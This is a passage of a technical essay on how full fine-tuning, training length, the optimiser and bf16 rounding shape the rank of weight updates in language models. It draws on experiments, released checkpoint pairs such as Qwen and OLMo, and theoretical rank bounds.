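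His final runs used a peak learning rate of 0.00002, and the AdamW optimiser typically moves a weight by about that much or less in one step. In bf16, a step of that size would change only weights smaller than about 0.008. In the first round, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

A matrix of differences from such a run is mostly exact zeros, with scattered jumps of at least one storage unit, so its rank depends on the number format as well as the training. Rounding could also distort a comparison between short and long runs, because steps taken at a low learning rate may not change the stored weights, however many steps there are.

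For the final runs, Altaf stored the weights in 32-bit precision and used bf16 only for the calculations. He then checked every run and found that at most about one weight in 100,000 had stayed the same. The check only requires counting the zeros in the update.

### One edited fact or ten

Altaf's datasets all contain thousands of varied examples, but much narrower training can produce a much lower rank. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on invented facts about 120,000 subjects until it recalled more than 95% of the facts. They then used full fine-tuning to change either a single fact or a larger set, and counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of each weight update, out of a possible 256.

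After full fine-tuning to edit one fact, the weight updates needed fewer than 40 directions, and those to the MLP matrices needed especially few. A square noise matrix of the same width would need about 156. So full fine-tuning can produce a fairly low-rank update without any cap on the rank, at least when the change is tiny.

The ranks became much higher when Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts, even when all ten received the same new answer. The ranks also became much higher when they tried to make the model forget one of its six relationships by training it to give the same answer for every subject. They plot these ranks but don't state the values.

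The runs with more facts also had more training, so their higher rank may not mean that more facts need more directions. To change one fact, the researchers repeated it 250 times and mixed in other facts that the model was supposed to keep, which by their stated proportions makes about 875 sentences. The training set for ten facts combined ten such sets, and the model made one pass over it. The ten-fact runs therefore had about ten times as much data and, at a fixed batch size, about ten times as many steps. The learning rate could differ too, because the researchers chose the best one for each experiment. As with the longer code runs, the design doesn't separate the effects of these changes on the rank.

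The number of trainable layers also had a large effect on the rank of the updates. For the ten-fact edits and the forgetting task, restricting training to some of the model's six blocks lowered the rank, in some cases tenfold, and the edits still succeeded. For single-fact edits, the same restriction raised the rank by at most 27%. Iofinova and Alistarh suggest that the changes become more diffuse when more layers can be trained, perhaps because the model slightly overfits the facts it is meant to keep. If so, part of the high rank comes from having many weights available and isn't needed for the edit.

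The range is similarly wide for vision models. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (*Reuse or Relearn?*, 2026) fully fine-tuned the image model DINOv2 on two sets of satellite images. The entropy effective rank of the updates was 39% of the maximum for labelling single images and 57% for mapping crops from a series of images. They attribute the difference to the second task being more complex, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not control for dataset size or the number of training steps.

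Iofinova and Alistarh also trained LoRA adapters on the same edits, so we can compare the rank of a full update directly with the rank that the task needs. A rank-32 adapter was enough to change one fact or to give ten facts the same new answer, but giving ten facts different answers required rank 64. The rank of the full update, however, rose sharply for both sets of ten edits. Choosing an adapter by that rank would have meant using one far larger than necessary for the ten edits with the same answer. They conclude that the rank measured under full fine-tuning is "not a helpful guide for LoRA rank selection".

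## Released models after large training runs

Altaf's small runs varied one factor at a time, but each used only a few million tokens. Developers train their released assistants on far more, and anyone can calculate the weight update by subtracting the published base model from the published instruct model. In these updates, stable rank tends to be higher where the weights moved further. The distance moved predicts stable rank much better than the limited information developers publish about training volume.

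### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. Seven compare a base model with its instruct version, three cover the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three compare a base model with a model specialized in code or mathematics. The table shows seven of the thirteen pairs. Size is the norm of the update (the square root of its energy) as a share of the norm of the starting weights. Stable rank and noise are shares of the maximum rank.

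| Update | Size | Stable rank | Noise | Stable rank as a share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 | 22% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.194 | 0.434 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.191 | 0.432 | 44% |
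| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.200 | 0.432 | 46% |

All thirteen updates are more concentrated than noise, by factors of 1.6 to 27. This includes the update for the model specialized for mathematics, which is 1.5 times as large as the weights it started from.

The instruct models are the best test of whether rank follows training volume. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an SFT dataset of more than a million examples and two passes over it. The stable ranks of the 0.5B and 1.5B Instruct updates differ more than fivefold, so training volume alone doesn't determine rank. Matrix shape can't explain the difference, because the two noise values are almost equal.

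The specialist models are another counterexample. They trained on far more data than the instruct models, according to Altaf. The Coder-0.5B update is eleven times the size of the 0.5B Instruct update but is more concentrated, with a stable rank of 0.194 against 0.280. A single strong direction doesn't explain this, since the participation ratio is also lower for Coder (0.545 against 0.657). At 1.5B, however, the Instruct update is much more concentrated than either specialist's. Altaf doesn't know why the 0.5B Instruct update is so spread out.

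However, in all three comparisons that share a base model, the larger training run ended with the higher stable rank. His own, much smaller instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a stable rank of 0.097, well below both releases from the same base. His run on SmolLM2-360M gave 0.025, compared with 0.039 for the official instruct model. The runs differ in much besides their length, but the direction matches that of his longer runs on code and the Llama experiment.

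### Larger models and later training stages

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured updates in 12 post-training chains, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It gives stable rank as a number of directions, averaged over matrices. The table lists its SFT updates in order of size, except for one whose listed starting checkpoint is doubtful.

| Model after SFT | Size | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
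| Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | 0.6% | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B SFT mixture | 1.9% | 64 |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT | 2.4% | 60 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B Instruct | 3.0% | 64 |
| Mistral-7B SFT | 3.8% | 20 |
| OLMo-2-7B SFT | 7.3% | 156 |
| MiMo-7B SFT | 18.9% | 382 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 82 |
| OLMo-3-7B Think SFT | 24.8% | 200 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B SFT | 29.0% | 278 |

Larger updates mostly have higher stable ranks. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if they had the same order, is 0.82. Across Altaf's thirteen pairs it is about 0.80, with Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct as the clear exception. It falls to 0.67 without the tiny DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2. This relationship doesn't follow from the definition of stable rank, which ignores the scale of a matrix. It could arise if training that moves the weights further also keeps adding directions to the update, but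 these are small collections of very different models.

Qi and colleagues don't compare the updates with noise. The formula for Gaussian matrices gives an average stable rank of about 1,260 for noise in matrices of Llama-2-7B's shapes. The other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have somewhat different shapes, but all of their SFT updates have far lower stable ranks than that.

The 90% energy rank is at least nine-tenths of the stable rank, so capturing 90% of the update's energy takes at least 344 directions per matrix on average for MiMo and at least 141 for OLMo-2-7B. Both numbers exceed the usual adapter ranks, so large SFT runs can produce updates for which a typical adapter couldn't capture 90% of the energy. The true 90% energy ranks are probably several times higher, but the stable rank isn't enough to determine whether they are as high as those Biderman and colleagues found on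 code.

Training stages after SFT barely change the total weight update. Qi and colleagues measured twelve follow-up transitions, in which preference tuning or reinforcement learning moved the weights by only 0.03% to 0.7%. Most of these updates have stable ranks between 10 and 30. The OLMo-2-7B update has a stable rank of 156.4 after SFT and 157.0 after all its post-training. Altaf found the same on OLMo 2 1B, where the size and shape of the full base-to-instruct update match those of the SFT update to within 0.001. So a long post-training pipeline doesn't necessarily produce a higher-rank update if nearly all of the weight change happens in one stage.

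### What else differs between released models

The size of a weight update is a poor measure of the amount of training, because the learning rate also determines how far the weights move. The Qwen team lowered the rate from 0.000007 to 0.0000007 during SFT, while Altaf's small runs peaked at 0.00002. The 1.5B Instruct weights ended up only 1.2% away from the base. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that the SFT stages of Olmo-3-7B moved its weights by 15% to 16%. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the public SFT dataset for the Olmo 3 instruct models has about 2.15 million examples. Qwen's dataset is of the same order of magnitude, so the number of examples doesn't predict the size of the update either.

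The training objective may matter too. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the entropy effective rank of updates to Qwen3-8B from different training stages. Updates from reinforcement learning of a world model, which predicts how the agent's environment will respond, had the highest rank. In the deeper layers, updates from supervised training of a world model had the lowest.

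Some developers also average the weights of several training runs. This should lower the measured rank if the runs share their strong directions but have independent scatter. Averaging four such runs would preserve the full energy of the shared directions but only a quarter of the scatter's energy. The averaged model could then look more concentrated than any of the individual models, however long each was trained.

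#### Rounding in stored checkpoints

Developers usually publish weights in bf16, and rounding to this format affects small updates most. Altaf found that 14% of the entries in the Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct update were exactly zero, compared with 39% in OLMo 2's DPO update and 52% in its reinforcement learning update. He also simulated the rounding error and counted the directions in each update that were stronger than any the error could produce. These were 78% of all directions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 13% and 3% for the two OLMo stages. The simulation exaggerates the error for weights that barely move, but most of the directions found by a simple count in the two OLMo updates may still come from rounding.

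Storing the weights in bf16 can by itself account for the zeros in the OLMo 2 1B DPO release, so a zero there doesn't mean that training left the weight unchanged. Shiromani repeated this DPO stage twice from the public SFT checkpoint, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. In both repeats, the distance the weights moved was within 1% of that in the release. After he rounded the weights to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of them were identical to the starting ones, compared to 47.9% in the release.

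#### The wrong parent checkpoint

A measurement can also go wrong because the two checkpoints are unrelated. Altaf first compared the OLMo 2 1B SFT model with the main version of the released base model. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so they were no more alike than two models with separate random starting points. He then used the final checkpoint of an earlier training stage, which is public only as a side branch and had a similarity of 0.995 to the SFT model. The stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake, because it was 0.077 for the unrelated pair and 0.080 for the correct pair.

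A similar problem may affect two chains in the GRRR study. Qi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone moved the weights of two Qwen3 models by about 8%, with stable ranks near 200, but by at most 0.5% in their four other runs of reinforcement learning from a base model. Altaf measured a movement of 8.4% from Qwen's own post-training of Qwen3-8B, so subtracting the listed base probably captured that post-training as well. In one of the chains, the listed "base" is the post-trained Qwen3-14B, and the SFT and reinforcement learning updates are almost identical. Qi and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that data and compute matter more than the choice of algorithm, but a shared mismatch with the listed base would also produce it. Comparing the checkpoints' weights with those of each candidate parent would settle the question.

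### The claim that post-training is superficial

Some researchers measure the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after training instead of the rank of the update. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 30 billion parameters. They computed the entropy effective rank of matrices from three randomly chosen layers of each model and found almost the same values before and after post-training. For example, one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions.

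They argue that effective rank measures how many dimensions a matrix actually uses, so post-training that leaves it unchanged probably preserves the singular subspaces (the sets of directions that the matrix acts on) and mostly recombines what is already there. They present this as support for the hypothesis that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training is superficial.

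The effective rank of the weights depends only on their singular values, so it can't show whether the singular subspaces stayed the same. It also can't show that the update has low rank. Qi and colleagues report that the MiMo SFT update has a stable rank of 382, but that adding it raised the stable rank of the weights only from 178.5 to 184.3.

Altaf tested this argument with his random-update experiment on Qwen3-0.6B. He tried the update with the real singular values and random directions, as well as Gaussian updates of the same size. He also added a Gaussian update to the instruct model. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

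| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base + Gaussian update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct + Gaussian update | 11.9% | not given |

The effective rank barely changes whether an update produces a working assistant or ruins the model, so an unchanged effective rank isn't evidence that the update was superficial.

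The base models answered in plain text after eight worked examples, while the instruct models used their chat format, so the difference between 59.5% and 64.5% doesn't cleanly measure what post-training added. Many answers from the damaged base models ran into the length limit, but this doesn't fully explain their low accuracy, because only 7% to 8% of their finished answers were right, compared with 63% for the intact base model.

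*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of capability. It fine-tuned OLMo models on Python code and found that the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's final outputs into token scores did not reliably predict how well the models learned.

### What the random-update test leaves open

The test shows that the effective rank of the weights can't determine whether post-training is deep, and Altaf says it isn't evidence that post-training is deep. The test used only one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had the largest of the seven base-to-instruct updates, at 12.7% of the weights. A random update as small as Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct's might do far less damage.

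Qi and colleagues tested more directly what post-training changed. They wrote each update in terms of the base matrix's singular directions and removed the part that only strengthens or weakens existing input-output connections. The remaining part connects inputs to different outputs or uses directions outside the base matrix's set. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, the model without the strength changes scored within 4.3 points of the full model. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points.

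This helps explain why the effective rank of the weights is so uninformative. It depends on the strengths of a matrix's directions, while most of the gain seems to come from changes in how those directions connect. These changes could be called superficial because they reuse what pretraining built, or deep because the behaviour depends on them, and the weight measurements don't favour either description.

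Shiromani measured how strongly an update affects a model's predictions compared with a random update of the same size. He calls this ratio leverage, and computes it for very small steps along the update. The SFT updates of Olmo-3-7B had a leverage of 5.4 to 5.7, and its preference-tuning updates reached into the thousands. Two long stretches of its pretraining had leverages of 0.78 and 0.95, slightly below random, though they changed the weights by 37% to 38%. A very long run can therefore move the weights a long way without the total change affecting predictions more than a random one would. Leverage doesn't measure whether the predictions got better, or how many directions were responsible.

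Removing directions from a released update gives only a rough estimate of how many the model needs, which is a separate question from how many the update has. Wu and colleagues' method, Timber, shrinks or removes the weakest directions, and they report small gains in average scores on all seven models. On Qwen3-0.6B, Timber's cutoff keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. Altaf removed the rest entirely and found no measurable change in accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. When he kept only about an eighth of the directions, which held 41% of the energy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.3%.

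These results are weak evidence that most of the update is dispensable. The base model already solves about as many of these problems in its own format, so GSM8K accuracy is a poor measure of what post-training added. Removing directions also shrinks the update, which affects accuracy by itself. When Altaf kept every direction and scaled the whole update to about three-quarters of its strength, accuracy on the full test set rose by 3.4 points.

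## Why longer training adds directions to an update

More training went with a higher-rank update in the Llama experiment, the longer code runs and most of the released models. The definition of rank doesn't guarantee this, because a run could keep pushing the weights along the same few directions, which would make its update larger and more concentrated. Whether the rank grows depends on what each training step adds to the steps before it.

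### One outer product per token

At each token position $t$, a layer multiplies an input vector $x_t$ by its weight matrix. Training also computes a vector $g_t$, which measures how the error would change if the layer's output at that position changed. The gradient for the weight matrix is the sum of $g_t x_t^\top$ over all positions. Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and has rank one. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate $\eta$, so the update after a whole run is

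$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t} g_t x_t^\top$$

The rank of this sum can't exceed the number of terms. One step on a single instruction example of 175 tokens, the average length in Altaf's data, therefore gives a rank of at most 175, below the 4,096 possible in a Llama-2-7B attention matrix. But 24 such examples have more than 4,096 tokens, and 1,000 have about 175,000. The token bound therefore allows a full-rank update for any ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

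Some networks have a tighter bound on the gradient's rank. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers, Balzano and colleagues give a gradient formula that has the matrix of output errors as a factor. That matrix has one row per output, so the gradient of a linear classifier with ten classes never has rank above ten. They also plot updates from linear and nonlinear image classifiers trained on ten-class datasets, and only a small portion of the singular values grow. These results are poor evidence about language models, which have an output for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Balzano and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory of low-rank training is almost entirely limited to linear networks.

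### How Adam breaks the token bound

Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by that gradient's typical recent size. It does this division separately for each entry of the weight matrix, so the step is no longer a sum of one outer product per token.

The simplest version of Adam drops the averaging and moves each weight by $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Two tokens are then enough to break the bound. The matrix on the left below is a sum of two outer products and has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3:

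$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same staircase pattern works at any width, so two tokens can in principle produce a step of rank 4,096. However, a few directions hold most of the energy. In a large staircase matrix, the two strongest hold 81% and the four strongest hold 90%.

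A realistic batch has many more tokens, and taking signs then puts more of the energy into new directions. If the entries of a gradient follow a bell-shaped distribution, the matrix of signs keeps a fraction $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its energy in a scaled copy of the gradient. The other 36% is new, and should look much like noise once the gradient has a few dozen directions of similar strength. Capturing 90% of the energy in such a step would take about 1,300 of 4,096 directions, even if the gradient itself used only a few dozen. This is a rough estimate, because real gradients are less regular. The optimiser alone could therefore account for a large part of the high ranks that Biderman and colleagues found on code, since their optimiser, LionW, takes this kind of sign step.

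*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) uses the sign step as a stand-in for Adam to work out how learning rates should scale. It computes the error on a single sample, so the gradient for a layer with one input vector has rank one, and taking signs leaves it at rank one. The analysis is therefore useful for the size of a step but misses the extra directions that taking signs can add to a gradient of higher rank.

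### Drift and random steps

Over many steps, the simplest model splits each step into two parts. One is a steady drift $D$, the same at every step, which comes from errors shared by most of the training data. The other is random and comes from the particular examples in the batch. If the random parts are independent, they partly cancel, and after $T$ steps the update is roughly

$$\Delta W_T \approx T D + \sqrt{T} N$$

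where $N$ has the size of one typical random step. The size of the update grows in proportion to $T$ if drift dominates and in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if the random part dominates.

Altaf's code runs allow a crude test. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the size rose from 6.3 to 10.1 as the steps rose from 680 to 1,820. On SmolLM2-360M it rose from 8.8 to 14.6 between 720 and 1,800 steps. If size grows as a power of $T$, the exponents are

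$$\frac{\ln(10.1/6.3)}{\ln(1820/680)} \approx 0.48, \qquad \frac{\ln(14.6/8.8)}{\ln(1800/720)} \approx 0.55$$

Both exponents are close to one half and far from one. Each is estimated from only two runs, but all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, scaled to their length, so the schedule doesn't distort the comparison.

The model also predicts the sizes themselves. Because Adam rescales every weight's gradient, purely random gradients would send each weight on a random walk with steps about as long as the learning rate. (Averaging makes the individual steps shorter, but neighbouring steps then point the same way, and the total distance comes out about the same.) Altaf's schedule has a root-mean-square learning rate of about 0.61 times its peak. For a model with $P$ weights in its attention and MLP matrices, the expected size is therefore

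$$0.61 \, \eta_{\text{peak}} \sqrt{T P}$$

$P$ is about 358 million for Qwen and 315 million for SmolLM2. The table compares this estimate with the sizes Altaf measured.

| Run | Steps | Measured size | Random-walk size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, code | 680 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.04 |
| Qwen, longer code | 1,820 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 1.02 |
| Qwen, instructions | 1,840 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, Wikipedia | 1,910 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 1.20 |
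| Qwen, scrambled Wikipedia | 1,920 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, DPO | 570 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM2, code | 720 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 1.51 |
| SmolLM2, longer code | 1,800 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 1.59 |
| SmolLM2, instructions | 1,840 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 1.60 |
| SmolLM2, Wikipedia | 2,080 | 17.4 | 9.9 | 1.76 |
| SmolLM2, scrambled Wikipedia | 2,090 | 20.8 | 9.9 | 2.10 |

On Qwen, the code, instruction and DPO updates are almost exactly the size a random walk would produce. The DPO control with half its preference labels swapped also has a size of 1.37. If most of an update's energy comes from batch-to-batch variation, that would explain why removing the preference signal barely changed the update's rank.

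The SmolLM2 updates are too large for a pure random walk. At a ratio of 1.5, more than half of the energy must come from steps that reinforce each other. Runs with larger ratios also have more concentrated updates, except that the two code runs are in the opposite order. Drift in a few directions would produce this pattern, which supports the idea that persistent errors concentrate the scrambled-text update by pushing it repeatedly in the same directions. The Qwen results fit this idea less well, because ordinary and scrambled Wikipedia text have nearly equal ratios but very different stable ranks.

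An update could match a random walk in size even if its steps weren't random. Drift that slows down as the model learns could produce the same exponent, and forces that pull the weights back could hide some drift. The Qwen DPO update has the size of a random walk, but its stable rank is far below that of Gaussian noise. The steps may vary randomly over time and still favour the same directions, because a layer's inputs are concentrated in some directions whatever the batch contains.

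### Why the early directions must slow down

Constant drift would make stable rank fall during training. The energy of a drifting direction grows with $T^2$ and that of the random part only with $T$, so the drifting direction's share grows. In Altaf's short code update on Qwen, the strongest direction holds 3.8% of the energy on average. If that direction were pure drift in a typical matrix and everything else were random, 2.68 times as many steps would multiply its energy by 7.2 and the rest by 2.68, raising its share to 9.6%. The stable rank would drop from 26 to about 10.

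The actual stable rank rose by 21%. Since the total energy grew 2.57-fold, the energy of the strongest direction must have grown only about 2.1-fold, and its strength about 1.46-fold. A random walk would have increased its strength 1.64-fold. For SmolLM2, the same calculation gives 1.49-fold growth in strength, compared with 1.58-fold for a random walk. The 1.46 and 1.49 figures are approximate because they combine a stable rank averaged over matrices with the size of the whole update. In both cases, the strongest directions grew more slowly than the rest of the update.

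Growth along a direction would slow if that direction served to reduce certain errors and had already removed most of them. Once the model has learned the most common patterns in the data, the errors that drove its earlier updates shrink, and the remaining errors push the weights in other directions.

A small example shows how this raises the rank without any noise. Ten directions all end at the same strength, and each approaches it exponentially at half the rate of the one before. At the start, the fastest direction dominates and the stable rank is about 1.3. One unit of time is how long the fastest direction takes to reach 63% of its final strength. After 10 units the stable rank is 3.7, and after 100 units it is 7.0. Between those two times, each doubling of the training time adds about one to the stable rank.

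Real learning speeds may not be spaced as neatly as in the example. But if they spread over several orders of magnitude, rank should rise with the logarithm of training time, quickly at first and then slowly. The Llama checkpoints run from 0.25 billion to 20 billion tokens, which is only about six doublings. A modest rise in rank over that range would fit the example, but the available figures are too rough to test this.

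Drift, saturation and random steps together can also make the rank fall before it rises. While the first directions are still drifting freely, their share of the energy grows, which lowers the rank. This matches the growing share of the strongest direction early in reinforcement learning, and the dip and partial recovery in rank during preference tuning of a LoRA adapter.

Under the saturation account, either the extra steps or the extra text could have raised the rank in the longer code runs. New files give the model new errors to correct, and more steps, even on the same files, would give the slower directions time to grow.

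### Learning one direction at a time

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger version of this idea in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. They show that under certain conditions a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns in separate stages, and that each stage raises the rank of a weight product by at most one.

Their proof covers models in which the trainable weights appear only as products $u_i v_i$. An attention layer has this form if its matrices are diagonal, with nonzero entries only where row and column numbers match. The rank of a product of two such matrices is the number of nonzero products $u_i v_i$ on its diagonal. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two factors obey

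$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the pull that the training data exert on the product. Each factor's growth is proportional to the other factor, so two tiny factors grow exponentially. Suppose that all of them start at about one millionth and that one direction has twice the pull of the next. When the first direction reaches full size, the second has only reached one thousandth. The error stays on a plateau while everything is small, drops quickly when the first direction arrives, and then stays level until the next one does.

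The proof assumes that training changes only the attention layers, that the starting weights are extremely small, and that no two directions reach full size at the same moment. It also assumes that the weights settle at a definite point after each stage. This can fail when the error function has an exponentially thin tail, as can happen with cross-entropy, the usual choice for language models.

The experiments drop most of these conditions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used Adam with cross-entropy loss and trained every layer with ordinary full matrices. In all four cases, the stable rank of the change in the attention products rose gradually, though it rose less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. At the end of training, the changes still had low rank compared with the products of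 the random starting weights, which serve as a noise baseline. On CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights led to lower final ranks and clearer stages.

These are training runs from scratch, and fine-tuning starts in a different situation. Its update starts at zero, but the weights don't. From the two equations above, the product changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(u_i v_i)}{dt} = (u_i^2 + v_i^2)\, g_i$$

With tiny weights, the bracket grows along with the product, which causes the exponential growth and the waiting. The bracket is already large when the weights are pretrained, and it changes little in a short run, so every direction starts to move at once, at a speed that depends on its pull and the strength of the existing weights. The strict one-at-a-time order therefore probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. Directions with a strong pull may still finish before weaker ones, as in the example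 with ten directions.

The studies also measured different matrices. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tracked products of two attention matrices, and the size of each attention head limits the rank of these products. Biderman and colleagues measured each matrix separately, including the MLP matrices, as did Altaf. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave open whether gradual rank increase can explain why LoRA works.

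### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

The drift-and-noise model predicts how training settings affect rank. Altaf held the batch size and weight decay fixed, and varied the learning rate only between DPO and his other runs, so his experiments don't test these predictions.

A higher learning rate should usually raise the rank. Under plain gradient descent, the drift distance depends on $\eta T$, while the energy of the random part depends on $\eta^2 T$. Doubling the rate and halving the number of steps therefore leaves the drift unchanged but doubles the random energy. If the number of steps stays the same, doubling the rate increases the energy of both parts by the same factor, but the early directions saturate sooner, which leaves more of the run for other directions to grow.

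Larger batches average out more of the variation between examples. For a given number of steps, this makes drift a larger part of each step and should lower the 90% energy rank. If the amount of data is fixed instead, a batch four times as large takes a quarter as many steps. With Adam at the same learning rate and mostly random gradients, the reduction in steps cancels the larger batch's effect on the ratio of drift to random energy, and the update is half as large.

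Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In full fine-tuning it pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their starting values, so it adds a small negative copy of the weight matrix to the update. Pretrained matrices have many directions and are less concentrated than typical updates, so this should raise the update's rank a little. A decay setting of 0.1 over Altaf's longer code run would have shrunk each weight by about 0.2%. For a weight of 0.02 that is 0.00004, compared with a typical movement of 0.0005, so the effect would have been minor. (He used no weight decay.)

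Over a much longer run, training could lower the rank of the weights $W$ while raising the rank of the update $\Delta W$. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) studies how weight decay and small-batch gradient descent together affect the rank of $W$, not $\Delta W$. Turning a full-rank pretrained matrix into a low-rank one requires an update that removes many directions, and such an update has high rank.

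In a LoRA adapter, weight decay acts on the two thin matrices, which amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product. This tends to reduce the number of directions in the update.

### Few trainable numbers can still give high rank

The rank a task needs can be much lower than the rank that training produces. Early evidence for this came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who measured not rank but how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning requires, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They chose a small set of random directions in the space of all the model's weights and trained only the distance to move along each one. With 200 such numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its full fine-tuning performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer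 numbers after the same amount of pretraining.

An update described by only 200 numbers can still have high rank, though people often cite this result in support of low-rank updates. Each random direction changes every entry of every matrix, so the change to one matrix is a weighted sum of 200 random matrices. That sum looks like Gaussian noise and has the same rank as the noise baseline. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on a 4,096-wide matrix has a much lower rank, even though it has 8,192 trainable numbers. The experiment is good evidence that a simple task requires little adjustment, but it doesn't show that the adjustment has to be low-rank or that full fine-tuning makes it low-rank.

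### A solution of rank about the square root of the constraints

A theorem does connect the amount of data with the rank that a solution needs. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs depend on the update linearly. The training data then affect the choice of update only through a limited number of linear measurements, one for each output on each example. With $N$ examples and $K$ outputs there are $KN$ of them. If a best-fitting update exists at all, then one exists whose rank $r$ satisfies

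$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN$$

The proof starts from any best-fitting update. If the update's rank is too high, it has more degrees of freedom than there are measurements, so some change to it leaves every training prediction the same. Making that change large enough lowers the rank, and the argument repeats until the inequality holds.

In Jang and colleagues' language experiments, $N = 32$ and $K = 2$, giving 64 measurements. This falls between $10 \times 11 / 2 = 55$ and $11 \times 12 / 2 = 66$, so a best-fitting update of rank 10 or less must exist. They also prove that from rank 11 upwards, LoRA training has no false minimum to get stuck in, provided the error function includes an arbitrarily small random disturbance. In the experiments, which used linearised models, adapters of different ranks all reached the same training error as full fine-tuning, but the lower ranks took longer, so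 a task can seem to need a higher rank when it only needs more training steps.

Full fine-tuning can miss a low-rank solution even without noise or a special optimiser. Suppose the data require only that the diagonal entries of an $n$ by $n$ update add up to $n$. Plain gradient descent from zero increases all the diagonal entries equally and stops at the identity matrix, which has $n$ directions of equal strength. A matrix with $n$ in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere fits just as well and has rank 1. Gradient descent reaches the identity because it is closer to the starting point, with squared entries that sum to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

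Applying the theorem to a language model requires deciding what counts as an example. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, each example has one prediction and a few possible labels. An instruction-tuned model predicts every answer token, and each prediction has one output per vocabulary entry. The table applies the inequality to 1,000 examples of 175 tokens each, treating every token as a training target, with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000.

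| What counts as a constraint | Number of constraints | Rank that is certain to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Each example | 1,000 | 44 |
| Each token | 175,000 | 591 |
| Each token and vocabulary entry | 5.6 billion | about 106,000 |

The last row applies the theorem literally and gives no useful guarantee, because the attention and MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B can't have rank above 4,096. Even with one constraint per token, the bound passes 4,096 at about 8.4 million tokens, fewer than many instruction datasets contain. The smallest figure, 44, holds only if each answer imposes a single constraint on the model.

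These are upper limits, so one that is too high to be useful isn't evidence that the task needs a high rank. Many tokens are easy to predict or repeat the same pattern, and their constraints overlap. The guarantees also rely on a linear approximation. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that it holds for many, though not all, fine-tuning tasks on language models. It is much less plausible for the specialised code and mathematics models, whose updates are about as large as the weights.

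### When an extra direction is worth learning

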